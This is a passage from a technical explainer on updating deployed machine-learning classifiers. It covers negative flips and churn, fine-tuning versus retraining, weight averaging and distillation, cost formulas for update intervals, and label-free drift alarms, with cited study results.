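Resetting the threshold doesn't always require new labels, because the owner can reuse the same held-out in-distribution examples as long as they still resemble the traffic. A lower target false-alarm rate requires more examples. At a 5% rate, about 50 of 1,000 examples score above the threshold, and chance typically shifts the rate by 0.7 percentage points, or about a seventh of its value. At 0.1%, only about 10 of 10,000 examples score above it, and chance typically shifts the rate by about a third of its value.

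### Inputs the new model gets wrong

Suppose the old classifier gets 90 of 100 dogs right and the new one gets 92. The new classifier may have corrected five of the old mistakes and made three new ones. Researchers call the new mistakes negative flips and usually report them as a share of all test inputs, here 3%. *Churn* covers every changed prediction, including the corrections. As with FPR95, the definitions vary. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports negative flips as a share of only the inputs the old model got right, which would give 3 out of 90, or 3.3%.

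Negative flips can make an improved model seem worse. Someone who asks a voice assistant the same thing every morning will notice at once if it stops understanding, but may need time to see that it makes fewer mistakes overall.

Retraining a model produces negative flips even when the architecture and training data stay the same. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained the same network twice on the same ImageNet pictures. The error rates were nearly identical, 30.24% and 30.29%, but 6.44% of the test images were ones the first model got right and the second got wrong. Replacing the first model with the second would introduce all those new mistakes with almost no change in overall accuracy.

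Fine-tuning reduces negative flips somewhat. In another of Yan and colleagues' tests, the labelled data grew and the old model had an error rate of 28.58%:

| Update | New error rate | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch | 23.65% | 3.98% | 8.91% |
| Fine-tune | 24.92% | 3.28% | 6.94% |

The last column is calculated from the other figures. Out of every thousand images, fine-tuning made 7 fewer new mistakes (negative flips) but corrected about 20 fewer old ones. An owner who compared only negative flips would therefore choose the fine-tuned model, even though it is less accurate.

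The two goals don't always conflict. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, updated text classifiers with more examples or with new classes. Their "retrained" models started again from RoBERTa, a general language model, rather than from random weights. These are the shares of test inputs that went from right to wrong:

| Texts and update | Retrained | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, then averaged with the old model |
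|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to an assistant, more examples | 3.3% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| Banking questions, more examples | 3.0% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| News articles, more examples | 3.4% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Requests to an assistant, new classes | 3.2% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Banking questions, new classes | 2.8% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| News articles, one new class | 3.5% | 4.2% | 3.6% |

Fine-tuning caused fewer negative flips than retraining in five of the six cases, with accuracy within 0.3 points. The exception may be due to chance, because the margins of error overlap.

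The last column comes from averaging each weight of the fine-tuned model with the same weight in the old one:

θ = w · θ_old + (1 − w) · θ_new

A larger w keeps the averaged model closer to the old one. The owner can adjust w after training, for example if users complain, and the averaged model takes no more compute to run. Averaging works because fine-tuning leaves the weights fairly close to where they started. In one case Schumann and colleagues examined, the retrained model ended up three times as far from the old one, and most mixtures of the two were inaccurate. Averaging also lowered accuracy by up to 0.7 points compared with retraining.

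An owner who retrains from scratch can use distillation, which trains the new model partly on the old one's predictions. If the label is "dog" and the old model gave 70% to "dog" and 30% to "cat", an equal mix of the two gives a training target of 85% "dog" and 15% "cat". Jiang and colleagues prove that this is roughly equivalent to minimising errors under a limit on churn.

Jiang and colleagues trained models on 1,000 examples and updated them with 1,000 more, averaging over 100 runs. For each method, they reported the lowest churn among models at least as accurate as a fresh one. On CIFAR-10, fresh models changed 52% of predictions, warm-started ones 48% and distilled ones 29%. These rates are so high partly because the models had so few training images. On 9 of 12 image datasets, the warm-started model wasn't accurate enough to qualify. Distillation had an advantage because its result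 was the best of nine settings, while an ordinary warm start has no such setting. But that probably doesn't explain a lead as large as the one on CIFAR-10.

Like self-labelling, distillation can pass on the old model's mistakes. Yan and colleagues reduce this problem by giving extra weight to examples that the old model got right. When they trained the same network twice, this cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35%. Averaging the outputs of many networks cut them to 1.70%, but required about 16 times as many weights. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) notes that the resources needed to train and run such a group grow in proportion to the number of models.

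*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) points out that adding classes makes negative flips more likely. When Yan and colleagues added classes, about 8% of images flipped from right to wrong, whether they fine-tuned or retrained.

These experiments measure changes in predicted class, but an update can also change which inputs the detector flags. The old and new thresholds might each accept 95% of dogs but reject different ones. In the worst case, 5% of dogs would be newly flagged with no change in the false-alarm rate.

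### How long to wait between updates

Frequent updates cost more, but they reduce the money lost to errors. In a hypothetical example, a classifier handles 100,000 inputs a day, and each error costs $0.10. Without an update, its accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points a day, which adds 10 errors to the daily total. The daily cost of errors therefore grows by k = $1 each day.

If an update costs R dollars and removes all the extra errors, then updating every T days costs an average of

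R/T + kT/2

dollars a day. The first term is the cost of updates and the second the cost of the extra errors. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

best interval = √(2R/k), average daily cost = √(2Rk)

| Update | Price | Best interval | Average daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch | $400 | 28 days | $28 |
| Fine-tune | $50 | 10 days | $10 |

Each fine-tuning update costs an eighth as much as retraining, but fine-tuning reduces the total cost by less than two thirds because the owner has to update more often and still pays for errors between updates.

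The interval between updates doesn't have to be exact. Waiting half or twice as long as the ideal raises the daily cost by 25%, and misjudging the price of an update by a factor of two raises it by only 6%.

A lasting difference in accuracy matters much more. Fine-tuning saves about $18 a day here, which is the cost of errors on 180 requests, or 0.18% of the traffic. If the fine-tuned model stays 0.18 percentage points less accurate than a retrained one, the extra errors cancel the saving. The 1.27-point gap in Yan and colleagues' test would cost $127 a day.

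It takes a lot of labels to detect a gap of 0.18 points. Suppose exactly one of the two models is right on a share d of inputs, and people label only those inputs. For the gap to be twice the sampling error, they need about

4d² / gap²

labels. That is about 12,000 if d is 10%, but only 1,100 if d is 3%. Reducing churn therefore makes validation much cheaper, as well as sparing users.

The owner can also combine the two kinds of update. Suppose each fine-tuning leaves errors that cost another $1 a day until the next full retraining. If the owner fine-tunes every 10 days, the daily cost of these errors grows by an average of $0.10 each day, and the same formula gives a best interval of 89 days between full retrainings. The total cost is about $19 a day, compared with $28 for retraining alone.

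All this assumes that errors increase steadily. If a new kind of malware appears suddenly, waiting for the next scheduled update may lead to many errors that an immediate update would have prevented.

### Forecasting when an update will pay

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, replace the assumption of steady growth with forecasts based on earlier models. They express the price of an update as a ratio:

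α = c / (eN)

Here c is the cost of retraining, e the cost of an error and N the number of predictions in each period. The denominator is what it would cost to get every prediction in the period wrong. In the invented example, with a period of one day, α is 0.04 for retraining and 0.005 for fine-tuning. The total cost, measured in the same units, is

α · (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in each period)

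Their method, UPF, decides at the start of each period:

1. It collects the error rates of past models on data from their own period and later ones.
2. It fits a simple linear regression that predicts a model's error rate from when the owner trained it, when the data arrived, the time between the two, and a measure of how much the data have changed.
3. It turns each prediction into a range of possible error rates.
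4. It adds up the likely future costs with and without retraining now. It retrains if the 95th percentile of the total is lower with retraining.

Step 4 guards against unexpectedly high costs. A version of the method that compared median costs did worse on five of six datasets. The forecasts don't depend on how the owner makes the new model, so the method works for both fine-tuning and retraining.

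Regol and colleagues also prove that the best schedule over T periods contains at most T − √(α/L) retrainings, where L is the largest difference in error between models from successive periods. In the invented example, L is 0.0001, so an owner who will shut the system down within 20 days should never retrain it. With steady growth, the limit is stronger, because retraining after t days saves kt dollars on each of the remaining T − t days, or at most kT²/4 in total. A single $400 retraining therefore can't pay for itself in less than 40 days.

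They tested UPF on seven datasets, two of them artificial. The others covered electricity prices, flight delays, fake reviews, critics' reviews of games, and photographs of wild animals. The rival methods included drift alarms, which retrain whenever a statistical test detects a change, and CARA, an earlier method that weighs the cost of retraining against an estimate of how outdated the model is. These are some of the results for electricity prices:

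| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost, α = 0.9 | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPF | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| CARA | 0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| ADWIN, a drift alarm | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

The drift alarm triggers retraining equally often regardless of what it costs, so it does worst when retraining is expensive. When retraining is cheap, UPF does best of the three, but it retrains less than half as often as it should. Its accuracy was 75%, compared with 83% for the best schedule.

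The comparison with CARA at the higher price is less convincing. Neither CARA nor the best schedule ever retrained, so their costs should be equal, but the table shows 2.78 and 2.68, presumably because the two figures come from different samples of the data. UPF's lead over CARA is no larger than this difference.

Averaged over a range of prices, UPF had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets. CARA was slightly better on flight delays, so the abstract's claim that UPF consistently beats the other methods on all seven is too strong. UPF's lead was tiny on fake reviews, where the costs were 0.1293 and 0.1294. Its largest lead was on wildlife photographs, where its cost was 3.05 and the next best method's was 3.74. But that test had only three trials, and the type of network could change from one period to the next, so a new model might be better for reasons unrelated to drift.

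UPF doesn't require a precise value of α. On the games dataset, α had to be wrong by a large factor before the total cost rose by more than 1%. But UPF needs labels from every period to measure past error rates. It had seven earlier periods to learn from in the main experiments, while a newly launched classifier would have none.

### Alarms that need no labels

The malware study by Berruz Chungata and colleagues tested alarms that use only the inputs. Their best alarm uses a one-class support vector machine to draw a boundary around most of a batch of malware, then counts how many samples in the next batch fall outside it. If the ratio of samples outside to samples inside changes by more than a set amount, the alarm triggers retraining and draws a new boundary.

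The classifiers had to tell two families of Android malware apart, not malware from harmless apps. There were 20 pairs of families, with each batch containing 50 samples of the family being monitored. These are the average results for a small neural network, with typical settings for each alarm:

| Schedule | Accuracy | Retrainings avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 82.5% | All |
| Retrain on every batch | 96.7% | None |
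| Retrain when the boundary alarm goes off | 94.9% | About 65% |
| Retrain when a clustering alarm goes off | 94.8% | About 58% |
| Retrain when a statistical test goes off | 93.8% | About 69% |

The boundary alarm saves 65% of the retraining cost but adds 1.8 percentage points of error, so it is worthwhile only if 0.65α > 0.018, or α is above about 0.028. At the invented prices, with one batch a day, this threshold is $277 per update. An owner paying $400 to retrain would therefore benefit from the alarm, while one paying $50 to fine-tune would do better to update every time.

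The accuracies used in this calculation are optimistic. Berruz Chungata and colleagues tuned the classifiers on the test samples, which they acknowledge makes the results an upper bound. They also tested each retrained model on the batch that supplied its training samples. In practice, an owner would have to classify most of that batch before anyone had labelled it. They trained a new model for every update, so their results don't show how well fine-tuning would have worked.

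The study also doesn't compare the alarm with a slower fixed schedule. Retraining on every third batch would avoid about two thirds of the retrainings without needing an alarm. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the alarm triggers retraining at good times or whether retraining a third as often is enough.

An alarm based on inputs can also go off when only the mix of inputs has changed and the model doesn't need an update.

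Relying on a fixed test set has the opposite problem. An owner who waits for the average score on an old test set to fall may update far too late for the classes that change fastest. Garg and colleagues compared OpenAI's CLIP models, trained on data up to 2020, with models trained on newer data. The older models looked slightly more robust on standard benchmarks, but they were about 8% less accurate at matching pictures and captions from 2021 and 2022, and the gap was wider for captions that mentioned COVID-19. In a separate classification test, the older models were about 1% worse on average but about 4% worse on motor vehicles.
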